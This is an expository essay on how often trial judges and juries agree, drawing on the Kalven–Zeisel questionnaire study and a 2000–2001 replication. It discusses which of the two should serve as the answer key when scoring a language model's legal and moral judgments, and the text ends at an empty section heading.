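# How often judges and juries agree, and which of them should be the standard for a model's legal and moral judgment

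## What judges and juries decide, and why a model might be scored against either

A jury is a group of people from the local community, usually without legal training, who decide a court case together. Professional judges decide cases too, and in some places the same charge can come before either. Close to two-thirds of the world's countries give lay people some part in deciding criminal cases, according to *Judgment by Peers*, a research review by Hans, Diamond and colleagues (2024). Since the 1950s, researchers have compared how professionals and lay people judge the same case. The two usually agree, and *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, by Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, confirmed this for American trials. The cases on which they differ now also matter for testing language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anyone measuring how well a model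 judges legal and moral questions needs human answers to compare with the model's, and has to choose whose answers to use.

A Wisconsin trial from the 1980s shows why the choice between judge and jury matters. Leroy Reed, aged 42, had been out of prison for nine years when he signed up for a mail-order course for private detectives and bought a gun to go with it. When a detective asked him for identification as he was hanging around the courthouse, Reed handed over the bill of sale for the gun. Officers sent him home to fetch it and arrested him when he brought it in. The law forbade convicted felons to possess firearms, and the prosecution had to prove that Reed was a felon, that he possessed a gun, and that he knew he possessed it. His lawyer told the jurors at the outset that Reed was a felon and had bought the gun, but that they ought to acquit him anyway. A psychologist testified that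 Reed read at a second-grade level and had borderline intelligence. Frontline's *Inside the Jury Room*, the first American television programme to put cameras in a jury room, shows the deliberations. The jurors first voted nine to three for acquittal, and after about two and a half hours all twelve voted not guilty.

The trial judge, Ralph Adam Fine, never says in the programme how he would have decided. But a judge who applied the three elements to the facts the defence had admitted would very probably have convicted. One juror thought the verdict would have been different if legal professionals had decided the case. The judge's view was clearer in the London trial of six Extinction Rebellion protesters, who the court heard had sprayed graffiti on Shell's headquarters or smashed its windows in April 2019. The judge told the jury that five of the six had no defence in law, even if their actions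 were morally justified. The jury cleared all six, as the BBC reported in *Extinction Rebellion*.

Suppose a language model is given the facts of Reed's trial and answers "guilty". Should that answer be marked correct? One of Reed's jurors, undecided at that point, raised a similar question, asking whether the jury had to follow the letter of the law or should use its conscience, as the defence lawyer had urged, since "otherwise it could be decided by a computer."

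### Who decides what

In a jury trial, the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear and explains the law. The jurors decide what happened, apply the law as the judge explained it, and announce a verdict. They deliberate in private and normally give no reasons. In a bench trial, there is no jury, so the judge also decides the facts and the verdict. Some countries use mixed courts, in which professional judges and lay people deliberate and vote together.

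Defendants can sometimes choose between a judge and a jury. In *The University of Chicago Jury Project*, Broeder (1959) described American states where a person accused of a serious crime could give up the jury, in some on request and in others only if the prosecution or the judge consented. Hardly anyone did so in New York, while most such trials in Chicago were bench trials. The cases that reach juries are therefore not a random sample of all the cases that courts decide, which matters when generalising from them.

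A jury can also acquit a defendant whom it believes guilty under the law, because it rejects the law or its use in that case. The acquittal stands because the American rule against trying anyone twice for the same crime prevents the prosecution from appealing. Lawyers call this power nullification, and jury instructions do not mention it. Reed's lawyer asked Judge Fine to tell the jurors about it. Fine agreed that the power existed but refused to mention it, saying that telling every jury would be "an invitation to anarchy".

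### What a verdict contains

A verdict of "guilty" or "not guilty" usually combines the answers to three questions. Suppose a man hits another with a bottle outside a bar and claims self-defence. The first question is what happened, including who moved first and what he was holding. The second is whether those facts meet each condition of the legal rule, which says roughly that a person may use reasonable force against an attack. One of those conditions raises the third question, whether the force was reasonable, which someone has to evaluate because no further fact about the bottle will settle it.

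Many legal rules contain a word like "reasonable" or "dishonest". In English theft cases, for example, the decision-maker must judge whether the defendant acted dishonestly by the standards of ordinary decent people, and so must consider what the community thinks. Other rules leave much less room for this kind of judgment. The rule in Reed's case required only that a felon had a gun and knew he had it.

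A judge and a jury can disagree at any of the three steps. The encyclopedia article *Jury* distinguishes disagreements over the evidence from disagreements over values, such as when a jury prefers a broader law of self-defence than the existing one. In practice the two often overlap, and the verdict does not show which kind of disagreement occurred. American criminal juries typically return a general verdict, which states only their conclusion. A special verdict would record whether the prosecution had proved each element of the crime. The legal scholar Sood explains that courts have mostly avoided special verdicts, partly out of concern that they would restrict the jury's freedom, including its power to nullify.

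The Reed film shows how much a general verdict can leave out. Some jurors thought Reed was plainly guilty and wanted to acquit because a conviction would do nobody any good. Others looked for a legal reason to acquit, suggesting that a man with his limitations perhaps did not fully *know* that he had a gun or that he was a felon. Another juror pointed out that the prosecution did not have to prove he knew he was a felon. One holdout never said that he found a reasonable doubt on the three elements. He told the others that he would go along with them and would never feel right about it. The verdict form recorded only "not guilty", so a model that gave that answer would match the jury whether it had any of these reasons or none of them.

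### How sure a decision-maker has to be

Judges and juries decide cases without being certain, so the law sets how strong the proof must be. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, such as a suit for money damages, the claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not.

The difference exists because some mistakes are worse than others. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) quotes Justice Harlan's opinion in *In re Winship*, the 1970 case in which the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires the reasonable-doubt standard. Harlan wrote that in a dispute over money, a mistake in favour of one side is generally no worse than a mistake in favour of the other. In a criminal case, he thought it far worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go.

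A little arithmetic turns that thought into a number. Let *p* be the probability, as the decision-maker sees it, that the defendant is guilty. A conviction is then a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and an acquittal is a mistake with probability *p*. If a wrongful conviction is *k* times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, convicting does less expected harm only when

*k*(1 − *p*) < *p*, which is the same as *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

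The threshold is 50% when *k* = 1 (the civil case), 90% when *k* = 9, and 95% when *k* = 19.

Legal systems rarely specify how probable guilt must be for a conviction. *'Not Guilty'*, by the philosopher Larry Laudan, gives about 90% as the usual interpretation of reasonable doubt, while another of his articles, *Need Verdicts Come in Pairs?*, works with 95%. The higher figure implies that a wrongful conviction is roughly twice as bad as the lower one implies. The conviction threshold is how strong the evidence must seem before a particular decision-maker will convict, and judges and jurors may set different thresholds even though they hear the same formula. If a judge convicts at 90% and a jury at 95%, and both think it 92% likely that the defendant did it, they will reach opposite verdicts even though they agree on the facts.

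A high standard of proof also makes an acquittal hard to interpret. As Laudan points out, an acquittal is consistent with any level of apparent guilt below the threshold, from proven innocence to highly likely guilt. A model may therefore sensibly answer yes to "did he do it?" and no to "should the court convict him?", so anyone who scores a model against verdicts has to ask the second question.

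### When a jury cannot agree

A judge in a bench trial always reaches a verdict, but a jury may not. Many courts require all the jurors to agree, and others accept a large majority. If too few jurors agree, the result is a hung jury with no verdict, and the prosecution may try the defendant again.

Unanimity rules usually cover acquittals as well as convictions, so one juror can block either. Povilonis (2026) argues that requiring unanimous acquittals makes problems with lone holdouts more likely and has no benefit.

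Second trials can turn out differently. Six doctors and nurses cracked windows at JP Morgan's offices in London during a climate protest in 2022. A jury in June 2024 could not agree on a verdict. The prosecution asked for a retrial, which ended in a unanimous acquittal, according to an account from barristers on the defence side, Garden Court Chambers' *Extinction Rebellion medics unanimously acquitted despite defences being withdrawn*. So "what the jury decided" is less solid than it sounds. It is what one group of twelve decided, and another twelve might have done otherwise. (The same goes for "the judge", of course. A different judge might have been on duty.)

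Hung juries also complicate the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which judge and jury reach the same verdict, because a hung jury has no verdict to compare. Suppose that in 100 trials, judge and jury agree in 72 and disagree in 18, and the jury hangs in 10. Counting the hung juries as disagreements gives an agreement rate of 72%. Leaving them out gives 72 out of 90, or 80%. Counting each as half an agreement gives 77%. Researchers have handled hung juries differently, and *The Hung Jury* notes that some might find the method of the best-known study questionable.

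### Two meanings of a correct verdict

Whether the judge or the jury got the case right depends on what "right" means, and Spencer separates two senses.

A verdict is correct on the *procedural* view if the evidence and the legal standard support it. A man who committed a robbery should therefore be found not guilty if the prosecution's proof was weak. The French mathematician Poisson took this view when he analysed jury errors in 1837, and later commentators summed it up by saying that the jury decides whether a defendant is "convictable". A verdict is correct on the *omniscient* view if an impartial and rational observer would give it with complete information and a full understanding of the law. The robber is then guilty however weak the proof was. If several honest eyewitnesses pick out the wrong man, convicting him may be correct on the procedural view but is a mistake on the omniscient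 view.

Both views are hard to apply. Nobody has the omniscient observer's information, except in the rare case where something like DNA evidence turns up later. The procedural view needs only what was in the courtroom, but Spencer concedes that applying "beyond a reasonable doubt" is itself subjective. Appeals don't resolve these difficulties, because when appeal judges speak of an error they normally mean that the trial broke a rule. A trial can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, as Laudan insists in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law*.

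Leroy Reed had the gun, and the evidence proved it. Unless there were good reasons to doubt what he "knew", the correct verdict was guilty on both the procedural and the omniscient view. Otherwise, the jury's answer was right only if a verdict should also express the moral sense of ordinary people, which neither definition includes. Lawyers mean this when they call the jury the conscience of the community.

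### Choosing an answer key

A reference standard is the set of human decisions against which a model's answers are scored. A researcher gives the model a batch of cases and counts how many of its verdicts match those decisions. The choice between judge and jury as the standard affects the score only in cases where they disagree, because the model's verdict then matches one and not the other.

The score measures agreement, not correctness. If the judge convicted an innocent woman and the model convicts her too, the model's answer is scored as correct. Judges and juries may likewise agree because both are right or because both are wrong in the same way. Spencer therefore does not treat the judge's verdict as a gold standard for measuring juries. *Judges and Juries* acknowledges that when the two differ, no data can show definitively that the judge is right and the jury wrong. Laudan sees no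 hard evidence that juries are correct more often than judges, and thinks the better reasons for having juries are political and social.

Sometimes a judge thinks the law requires one outcome but prefers another. In the Chicago project that Broeder described, several judges commented on first-offence drunk-driving cases in which the jury had acquitted. They wrote that they would have had to convict but were pleased that the jury had not. A few questionnaire remarks are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model might need to be scored against separate standards on what the law requires and what should happen to the defendant, even when the same judge supplies both.

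The question is whether a model's legal and moral judgment should be scored against professional judges, who know the law, against juries, who bring a wider range of backgrounds and values to a case, or against each for different questions. The oldest evidence comes from trial judges who told researchers how they would have decided the cases their juries were deciding, which is called the judge's hypothetical verdict. In mixed courts, professional judges and lay people vote on the same defendant. Experiments give the same written or recorded case to judges and lay people separately. Statisticians have asked what agreement can reveal about accuracy when nobody knows the truth, and more recent studies give cases to language models and compare their answers with human ones. These methods differ in what they hold constant. A judge who gives a hypothetical verdict has sat through the same trial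 as the jury but doesn't have to sentence anyone based on it, and in an experiment no one is sentenced based on either group's answers.

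## The first large study: judges' answers in The American Jury

To compare judges with juries, Harry Kalven, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the social scientist Hans Zeisel asked trial judges what they would have done if there had been no jury. This was the closest they could get to trying the same defendant twice, once before a judge alone and once before a jury. Their book, *The American Jury* (1966), grew out of the Chicago project that Broeder had described seven years earlier, and for decades researchers used it as the benchmark for newer studies.

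### How the study worked

The researchers posted questionnaires to about 3,500 trial judges across the United States, and about 550 took part, according to a 1967 review, also called *The American Jury*, by the Yale law professor Abraham Goldstein. Eisenberg and colleagues give the exact count as 555 judges in 47 states and the District of Columbia, who reported on 3,576 criminal jury trials from 1954, 1955 and 1958, an average of between six and seven each.

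For each trial, the judge filled in a form with the details of the case, the jury's verdict and the judge's own hypothetical verdict. Broeder reports that the researchers asked judges to commit to their own verdict before the jury came back, since hearing a jury acquit could make a judge doubt the evidence. But the judges received the forms by post and filled them in unsupervised. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) lists influence from the jury's decision among the risks of comparing real verdicts with hypothetical ones. When the two verdicts differed, the judge also wrote down, after the jury came back, why it had decided as it did.

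The form had two versions, the first used for 2,385 trials and the second for 1,191. The second added questions about whether the defendant's guilt or innocence was "very clear" on the facts or a "close question", and about how hard the evidence was to understand.

The great advantage of this design is that the judge and jury sat through the same trial, with the same witnesses, lawyers and defendant. Comparing jury trials with bench trials would be misleading, because defendants and their lawyers choose a jury when they think it will help them.

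### One table, several agreement rates

The full results fit in a small table. Each figure is a percentage of all 3,576 trials, and the totals are simple addition.

| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts | Jury hangs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge would acquit | 13.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 16.7% |
| Judge would convict | 16.9% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 83.3% |
| Total | 30.3% | 64.2% | 5.5% | 100% |

Judge and jury both acquitted in 13.4% of trials and both convicted in 62.0%. They therefore agreed in 75.4% of trials, if a hung jury counts as no agreement.

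Kalven and Zeisel preferred a simpler table with no column for hung juries, so they counted half of the hung juries as acquittals and half as convictions. The jury hung and the judge would have convicted in 4.4% of trials, and half of these (2.2%) then count as agreement. So does half of the 1.1% in which the jury hung and the judge would have acquitted. This raises the agreement rate to 78%, the figure people usually quote.

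The third method leaves out hung juries, which were 5.5% of the trials. The agreement rate is then 75.4% divided by the remaining 94.5%, or about 80%. Spencer used this method to estimate how accurate juries are.

Kalven and Zeisel had two reasons for splitting the hung juries evenly. First, an experienced prosecutor told them that about half of hung juries had the same effect as an acquittal, because the prosecution dropped the case or lost the retrial. *The Hung Jury* points out that this was one man's estimate, with no court statistics behind it. Second, only some of the jurors in a hung jury disagree with the judge, so it seemed fair to count half a disagreement. However, the few votes they had from hung juries don't suggest an even split. They knew the final vote in only 48 of them, and the majority favoured conviction in 63% and acquittal in 24%, with the rest tied.

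How hung juries are counted makes little difference to the agreement rate. They made up 5.5% of the trials, so counting every one as an agreement would raise the rate only to 80.9%. The 5.5% may be too low, because the instructions did not make clear whether judges should report trials that ended in a hung jury, and Kalven and Zeisel acknowledged that some judges may have left such trials out.

Counting convictions as agreement only when they are on the same charge lowers the agreement rate more than any treatment of hung juries does. Many defendants face several charges, and a judge and jury who both convict may convict on different ones. They convicted on the same charge in only 56.8% of trials. Eisenberg and colleagues calculate that adding the trials in which both acquitted brings the agreement rate to about 70%.

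So a single study supports figures from 70% to 80%, and writers have used the whole range. Hans and Vidmar (1991), in *The American Jury at Twenty-Five Years*, checked how books about juries reported the result and found "about 70 percent" in one, "80 percent of the time" in another, and 75% and 78% elsewhere. Even specialists slip. Eisenberg and colleagues describe 75.4% as the rate "excluding" hung juries, when it is the rate that counts them as failures to agree. (Part of any such rate would also arise by chance, since judges and juries both convict most defendants.)

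### Who would have convicted

When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Juries acquitted in 16.9% of trials when the judge would have convicted (about 600 trials), and convicted in 2.2% when the judge would have acquitted (about 80). If judges and juries had been equally strict and had differed only through accidents of attention or temperament, the two numbers would have been about equal. Eisenberg and colleagues ran a standard test of that possibility and found that it would be extremely unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

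Juries acquitted 30.3% of defendants, while the judges would have acquitted only 16.7%. But some defendants did worse with a jury, which convicted about one in eight of those the judge would have acquitted.

Farrell and Givelber give the book's wider count of disagreements, which includes disputes over the charge. About two-thirds were over whether the defendant was guilty of anything, 17% were over which crime he was guilty of, and in the remaining 17% the jury hung. The jury was more lenient than the judge in 87% of the disputes over guilt. The judge would have convicted in 79% of the cases where the jury hung.

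Judges and juries disagreed much more about some crimes than others. In Broeder's interim report, based on the first 1,500 criminal questionnaires, they disagreed most often in statutory rape cases, 40% of the time. In nearly all of those disagreements, the jury acquitted where the judge would have convicted.

### Why they differed, according to the judges

Kalven and Zeisel sorted the judges' explanations into five kinds: the evidence, the jury's feelings about the law, its feelings about the defendant, a mismatch between the lawyers, and facts that only the judge knew. A judge could name several for the same case. They called feelings about the law or the defendant "sentiment", though "values" is now the more common word.

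*The American Jury* reports that evidence and values both played a part in 45% of disagreements, evidence alone in 34% and values alone in 21%. Kalven and Zeisel could therefore say that values played a part in two-thirds of the disagreements (45% plus 21%), although evidence played a part in even more (79%).

Other percentages are also published for the study. *Jury Research in America* (Erlanger, 1970) gives the evidence as the cause of about 54% of disagreements, feelings about the law 29%, feelings about the defendant 11% and everything else 6%. These figures are weighted, so a disagreement with several causes contributes a share to each. The two sets are compatible, since splitting the mixed 45% evenly would give evidence 56.5% and values 43.5%, which is close to the weighted result.

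According to the judges, jurors had a broader idea of self-defence than the law did, and were less sympathetic to victims who were partly to blame for the harm. They disliked convicting over trivial damage. They were lenient when the defendant had already suffered enough, for example by getting hurt while committing the crime, or when an equally guilty partner had received better treatment. Police misconduct sometimes counted in the defendant's favour. Jurors also rejected a few laws, mostly ones that regulate private habits.

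Juries treated 56% of the defendants who aroused their sympathy more leniently than the judge would have, compared with 27% of average defendants and 13% of unattractive ones. Jurors' values could also work against the defence. Erlanger notes some evidence that juries could be harsher than judges in cases of narcotics, child neglect and certain sexual offences, where the judge would have reduced the charge because the proof was weak.

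Kalven and Zeisel did not think that juries were confused. According to Goldstein, the judges rated the evidence as easy to understand in 86% of trials and very difficult in 2%. Judges and juries disagreed no more often in the difficult trials, and juries asked more questions and deliberated longer when a case was hard. However, the judges thought the jury's decision was "without merit" in a third of the cases in which they disagreed with it. They presumably saw some merit in its decision in the other two-thirds.

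Kalven and Zeisel also concluded, by a process of elimination, that juries required more proof to convict than judges did. A judge who sees only the acquittal may attribute it to a different reading of the evidence, when in fact the jury read the evidence the same way but wanted more proof. How much proof to demand is partly a moral question, so the "evidence" category probably contains some disagreements about values.

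### Close cases and the liberation hypothesis

To explain why evidence and values appeared together so often, Kalven and Zeisel proposed the liberation hypothesis. Jurors usually feel bound by the evidence, but when it could support either verdict, the doubt frees them from "the discipline of the evidence" to follow their sympathies. Suppose a jury likes a defendant who hit a man in a bar, and two witnesses disagree about who swung first. The jurors can believe the witness who favours him and feel they have only done their job. If five witnesses and a film all show him swinging first, the jurors' sympathy is much less likely to affect their verdict.

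If the hypothesis is right, judges and juries should disagree mainly in close cases. The second version of the questionnaire allows a check, because judges used it to rate how clear each of the 1,191 cases was. Judge and jury agreed in 614 of the 675 cases that the judge called clear (91%) and in 307 of the 516 close ones (59%). The treatment of hung juries can't explain a gap that wide, since juries hung in only about 10% of close cases and 2% to 5% of clear ones. Even if every hung jury was counted as a disagreement, agreement without them would be about 66% in close cases and at least 93% in clear ones.

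The liberation hypothesis predicts this pattern, but so does a simpler theory, in which jurors have no sympathies and judge and jury both weigh the evidence honestly but imperfectly. They will agree when the proof is very strong or very weak, and differ when it is near the threshold for conviction, because there a small difference in weighing changes the verdict. If the jury's threshold is also a little higher, then in most disagreements the jury will acquit where the judge would have convicted. The pattern therefore doesn't show that jurors' values influenced their verdicts. For evidence of that, Kalven and Zeisel had to rely on what the judges wrote about their juries.

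Kalven and Zeisel's use of the word "close" is also a problem. Farrell and Givelber observe that Kalven and Zeisel made little use of the judges' clear-or-close ratings when they developed the hypothesis, perhaps because the first 2,385 questionnaires had not asked for them. A case apparently counted as close if the judge had given both evidence and values as reasons for the disagreement, so it is unsurprising that values mattered in the close cases.

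Judge and jury disagreed in 61 of the clear cases, nearly a quarter of all the disagreements in the second sample. Doubt about the evidence can't have liberated those juries, unless they saw doubt where the judge saw none. Leroy Reed's acquittal was similar, since his lawyer had admitted the main facts from the start. Kalven and Zeisel mentioned disagreement in clear cases in a footnote and did little more with it.

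For anyone scoring a language model, the split between clear and close cases matters more than the overall agreement rate. Answer keys from judges and juries would give different marks in at most one in eleven clear cases, but could differ in as many as two in five close ones. People who build tests for models tend to pick hard cases, and may not notice that this makes the choice of answer key much more important.

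### The same question in civil trials

Judges also filled in questionnaires for civil trials, and in those the lopsidedness disappeared. Broeder's interim report covers about 1,500 personal injury cases. Judge and jury agreed on liability, that is, on whether the defendant had to pay anything, in 83% of them. The jury alone found for the injured person in 9% and the judge alone did in 8%. Overall the judges would have found for the plaintiff in 57% of cases and the juries did in 58%. The larger final sample had slightly less agreement, 78% in Erlanger's account and 79% in *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, and again neither side leaned towards plaintiffs. (None of the three gives a treatment of hung juries for these civil figures.)

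A simple explanation is that civil and criminal trials use different standards of proof. Decision-makers can differ much more in how strictly they apply "beyond a reasonable doubt" than "more likely than not." If juries in criminal trials are mostly more cautious about convicting, rather than more lenient toward everyone, we would expect roughly this pattern in civil trials. But Kalven and Zeisel did not test this explanation.

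Erlanger saw a problem with the claim in *The American Jury* that juries understand the evidence. The claim rested partly on the argument that confused juries would err in both directions, whereas criminal juries mostly disagreed with judges in one direction. In civil cases, disagreements went both ways, so by the same reasoning civil juries might be confused. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* partly answers this, because judges and juries agreed as often in difficult civil cases as in easy ones, and the judges rarely thought the verdicts unreasonable.

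Juries and judges did differ over money. When juries found a defendant liable, they awarded on average about 20% more than the judge would have. Broeder's earlier figures suggest that it depended on who was paying:

| Defendant | How much more the jury awarded than the judge |
|---|---|
| An individual | about 10% |
| A corporation, city or state | about 25% |
| A railroad | about 30% |

Broeder concluded that juries adjusted awards to what the defendant could afford and that judges paid less attention to this. Juries were also eight percentage points more likely than judges to hold a city or state liable, but only two points more likely to hold a corporation liable. The agreement rate on liability doesn't show these differences. A model tested only on who should win would score about equally well against either standard, but if it had to name a sum, the choice of standard would matter again.

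The civil results are the least documented part of the project. Kalven and Zeisel planned a companion volume that never appeared, and Zeisel told Hans and Vidmar in a 1991 interview that he was "heartbroken" about it. A later attempt to analyze the data failed partly because someone had lost the codebook, which explained what the numbers meant.

### Objections and replies

Goldstein thought the hypothetical verdict was a fundamental weakness. Jurors had to live with their decision, while the judge was "psychologically free to affirm the legal norm" because no one would go to prison as a result. Kalven and Zeisel replied that judges decide cases without juries all the time, so giving a verdict was routine for them. Hans and Vidmar found this unconvincing. Judges who knew they were in a study might, for instance, have tried to guess what the jury would do.

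The study exaggerates how much more lenient juries are if judges wrote down the strict legal answer because it had no consequences, but it exaggerates agreement if they tried to predict the jury's verdict. Farrell and Givelber add that judges may simply have weighed the evidence less carefully when the decision wasn't theirs, which would usually reduce agreement. The questionnaires can't show which of these effects was largest. Goldstein suggested looking at cases that judges had decided alone, even if they were not the same cases, and was surprised that Kalven and Zeisel had done so little of this.

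The judges' reasons for disagreements are less reliable than the verdicts they reported. A judge has at least a good idea of what verdict he would have given, but he was not in the jury room. Goldstein objected that a judge who wrote that jurors had acquitted because they disliked the gambling laws might only have been repeating what lawyers generally believe about jurors. Kalven and Zeisel admitted that they could not be certain the judges had real insight. The project had recorded deliberations in federal jury rooms in Wichita with the court's permission, but that led to a hostile Senate hearing, and in 1956 Congress made such eavesdropping a crime. Its researchers also interviewed more than 1,500 jurors in Chicago and Brooklyn, but mainly about how they had voted.

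The Supreme Court still drew on the judges' explanations in *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), which held that states must offer a jury trial in serious criminal cases. The Court cited Kalven and Zeisel for the view that juries that differ from judges are usually "serving some of the very purposes for which they were created". This is close to the idea of the jury as community conscience, and the Court presented it as a research finding. Farrell and Givelber object that nobody had checked whether the judges were right about their juries' motives. The large table is decent evidence that juries acquitted more often than judges would have, but not that conscience was the reason.

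About one in six of the judges approached took part, and they may have been unusually interested in juries or unusually favourable to them. Two British researchers, Bottoms and Walker, showed in 1972 that the sample had too few cases from the South and that its acquittal rates for some crimes differed from official figures. Kalven and Zeisel replied that they had been working with imperfect data, that their book had already admitted most of these problems, and that other data supported its conclusions. That is a fair defence of doing the study, but a weaker reason to apply its 78% agreement rate to every American court, let alone to courts elsewhere.

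Several reviewers complained about small subgroups. There are plenty of trials behind the basic table, but the book goes on to divide them by crime, type of defendant, quality of lawyer and reason for disagreement, until some comparisons rest on a handful of cases. It gives no significance levels, so readers can't easily tell which differences might be luck. Kalven and Zeisel conceded in the book that this slicing had "exhausted our sample", and Zeisel later told Hans and Vidmar that "we were generous to our data". Narcotics cases show why readers should be wary. Broeder's interim report has no disagreements in them at all, yet the finished book lists narcotics among the offences where juries could be harsher than judges. (Counting disputes over the charge, and not just over guilt, may explain part of the change.)

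Baldwin and McConville, who tried to repeat part of the study in Britain, questioned whether agreement meant much, since a judge and jury may reach the same verdict for completely different reasons. Kalven and Zeisel said they had not set out to evaluate juries. But they called the judge's view a "baseline representing the law" and described the jury as waging a "modest and subtle" war with the law, so readers understandably came away thinking that the judge's answer was the correct one. The judge's answer is a reasonable baseline for what the law required, but not for whether the defendant had done what he was accused of.

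Kalven and Zeisel compared their work to a first expedition to the bottom of the sea, and wrote that the only way to correct its mistakes was to send another. Later researchers asked American judges the same question, and a 2000–2001 study also gave questionnaires to the jurors.

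## Later studies that repeated the question

Two American teams later put Kalven and Zeisel's question to judges while studying something else. Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, wanted to know whether it helps jurors to take notes and to put written questions to witnesses. They allowed or ruled out each practice at random in 75 civil and 85 criminal trials, held before 103 judges in state and federal courts, and judges and jurors then filled in questionnaires. In the criminal trials, according to *Jury*, judge and jury agreed 74% of the time. The judge alone would have convicted in 23%, and the jury alone convicted in 3%, which in a sample of 85 is two or three trials. (The three figures add up to 100%, so they must either leave out hung juries or divide them between the two verdicts.)

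The other team studied hung juries for the National Center for State Courts, which does research for American courts. The data the team gathered in 2000 and 2001 come much closer to a repeat of the 1950s study, and Eisenberg and colleagues used them to make the comparison. This time jurors and lawyers answered questions too, so researchers no longer had to rely only on the judge's view of the jury.

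### Four courthouses

The trials took place in Los Angeles, Maricopa County (which includes Phoenix, Arizona), the Bronx and Washington, DC. The team wanted busy courts, and it included Los Angeles and Washington because of reported concerns about hung juries there. It studied only felony trials (those for more serious crimes) and left out death-penalty cases.

Once the jury began deliberating, court staff gave the judge a two-part form. The judge wrote down a hypothetical verdict and rated the evidence before the jury returned its verdict, then recorded a reaction to the jury's decision. Jurors received their own forms after the trial. Judges returned questionnaires in 91% of the trials and about 80% of jurors returned theirs, whereas in the 1950s only one in six of the judges approached took part. But some judges skipped the most important question, and Eisenberg and colleagues count 79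 trials without a hypothetical verdict. They had answers from both judge and jury for 290 trials that ended in a verdict and 28 that ended in a hung jury.

The form asked for the judge's own verdict and, separately, for a forecast of the jury's, which also helps with the old worry that judges might report a guess at the jury's verdict as their own. Farrell and Givelber report that judges forecast an acquittal in 77 of 264 trials (29%) but would themselves have acquitted in only about 19%. Most of them evidently treated the two questions as separate.

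The judges' forecasts were not very good, though. They were right 81% of the time, while forecasting a conviction in every trial would have been right 70% of the time. The judges' own verdicts matched the jury's almost as often as their forecasts did. A judge who can't foresee an acquittal may not understand it afterwards either, which is a reason to be wary of the explanations the 1950s judges gave for their juries' acquittals.

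### Nearly the same agreement rate

Eisenberg and colleagues split the hung juries evenly, as Kalven and Zeisel had done, so they could compare the two studies.

| Share of trials, with hung juries split evenly | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Only the judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

The agreement rate was 75%, compared with 78% in the 1950s, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap is a little wider if hung juries count as disagreements, with judge and jury agreeing in 223 of 318 trials, or 70.1%, compared with 75.4% in the older study. (The article's text gives 70.5%, but the counts in its table work out to 70.1%.) If hung juries are excluded, the rate is 77%, compared with 80%.

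Hans and Vidmar had expected more disagreement than this. Juries had come to represent their communities much better since the 1950s, while judges still came from a narrower part of society. The Supreme Court had since required states to provide lawyers for poor defendants in serious cases and required the police to tell suspects about that right. Farrell and Givelber note that 73% of defendants in the 1950s study were white, compared with 31% of felony defendants in the largest American counties in 2002. The agreement rate hardly changed despite all these differences, so it is probably not peculiar to the 1950s.

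The direction of disagreement did change somewhat. Juries were still usually more lenient than judges, but cases in which the jury convicted and the judge would have acquitted rose from 14% to 24% of all disagreements, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. The change looks larger among defendants whom the judge would have acquitted. Farrell and Givelber, who leave out hung juries and count a conviction on any charge as a conviction, find that juries acquitted 86% of these defendants in the 1950s and 67% (37 of 55) in 2000–2001. When the judge would have convicted, juries agreed 79% of the time in both periods.

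In these courts, juries convicted about a third of the 55 defendants the judge would have acquitted, so juries are not simply more lenient than judges. However, 55 is a small number. The older sample also included minor offences such as drunk driving, while the newer one had only felonies, so the difference between the two may come more from the cases than from the juries.

The judge would have convicted in 22 of the 28 trials with hung juries (79%), compared with 81% of all trials. There is therefore little sign that judges saw these cases differently from the rest.

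### Different places, different juries

The overall figures conceal a wide spread between the four courts. The table leaves out hung juries.

| Court | Agreement rate | Trials where only the judge would convict | Trials where only the jury convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 88% | 7 | 1 |
| Maricopa County | 89% | 3 | 6 |
| The Bronx | 66% | 16 | 7 |
| Washington, DC | 64% | 25 | 2 |

In Maricopa County, the jury was more often the harsher of the two, the reverse of the usual pattern, but nine disagreements are too few to rule out chance. Washington supplied almost half of all the trials in which only the judge would have convicted. In the other three courts combined, only the judge would have convicted in 26 trials and only the jury convicted in 14, so judges were still harsher more often, but the imbalance was much smaller.

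The courts in Phoenix and the Bronx were trying different cases, so Eisenberg and colleagues warn against concluding that people in Phoenix think more like their judges than people in the Bronx do. If Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, for example, prosecutors will consider it when they decide which cases to settle with a plea bargain, and defence lawyers will consider it when they advise clients whether to accept one or go to trial. The cases that reach trial in the Bronx will then differ from those in Phoenix, and the agreement rates could differ even if the judges and jurors in the two places were interchangeable.

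Farrell and Givelber's figures suggest that agreement rates varied between courts partly because of something about the places themselves, and not only because of the mix of cases. Judge and jury agreed in 86% of the trials that the judge thought clear and in 69% of those the judge thought close. If closeness were all that mattered, every court's agreement rate would fall between those two figures, but the actual rates ranged from 64% to 89%. This check is crude, because "close" covers a lot of different cases.

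Race is one possible explanation for the differences in agreement between courts. In the Bronx, 72% of the judges were white but only 14% of the jurors in the study were, and Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that agreement might be higher where judges and jurors resemble each other more. But Los Angeles also had a large gap, with 79% of judges and 36% of jurors white, and its agreement rate was 88%. Juries that acquitted when the judge would have convicted were on average 37% Black, compared with 20% to 23% in the other trials. Much of that gap came from differences between the four courts, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for them.

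Jury size doesn't explain the pattern either. Arizona uses juries of eight for most felonies, and the other three courts use twelve. According to *Jury*, smaller juries are more likely to reach an aberrant verdict, so one might have expected less agreement in Maricopa County, but it had the most.

All four courts are in big cities, and Eisenberg and colleagues called for a replication in more places. Farrell and Givelber used the same four courts when they returned to the subject five years later, as Spencer had for his estimates of jury accuracy. The spread between courts makes it harder to score a model against juries. A jury is supposed to speak for its community, and a model that agreed with the judges would have scored much lower against verdicts from Washington than against verdicts from Phoenix.

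### How strong the evidence had to be

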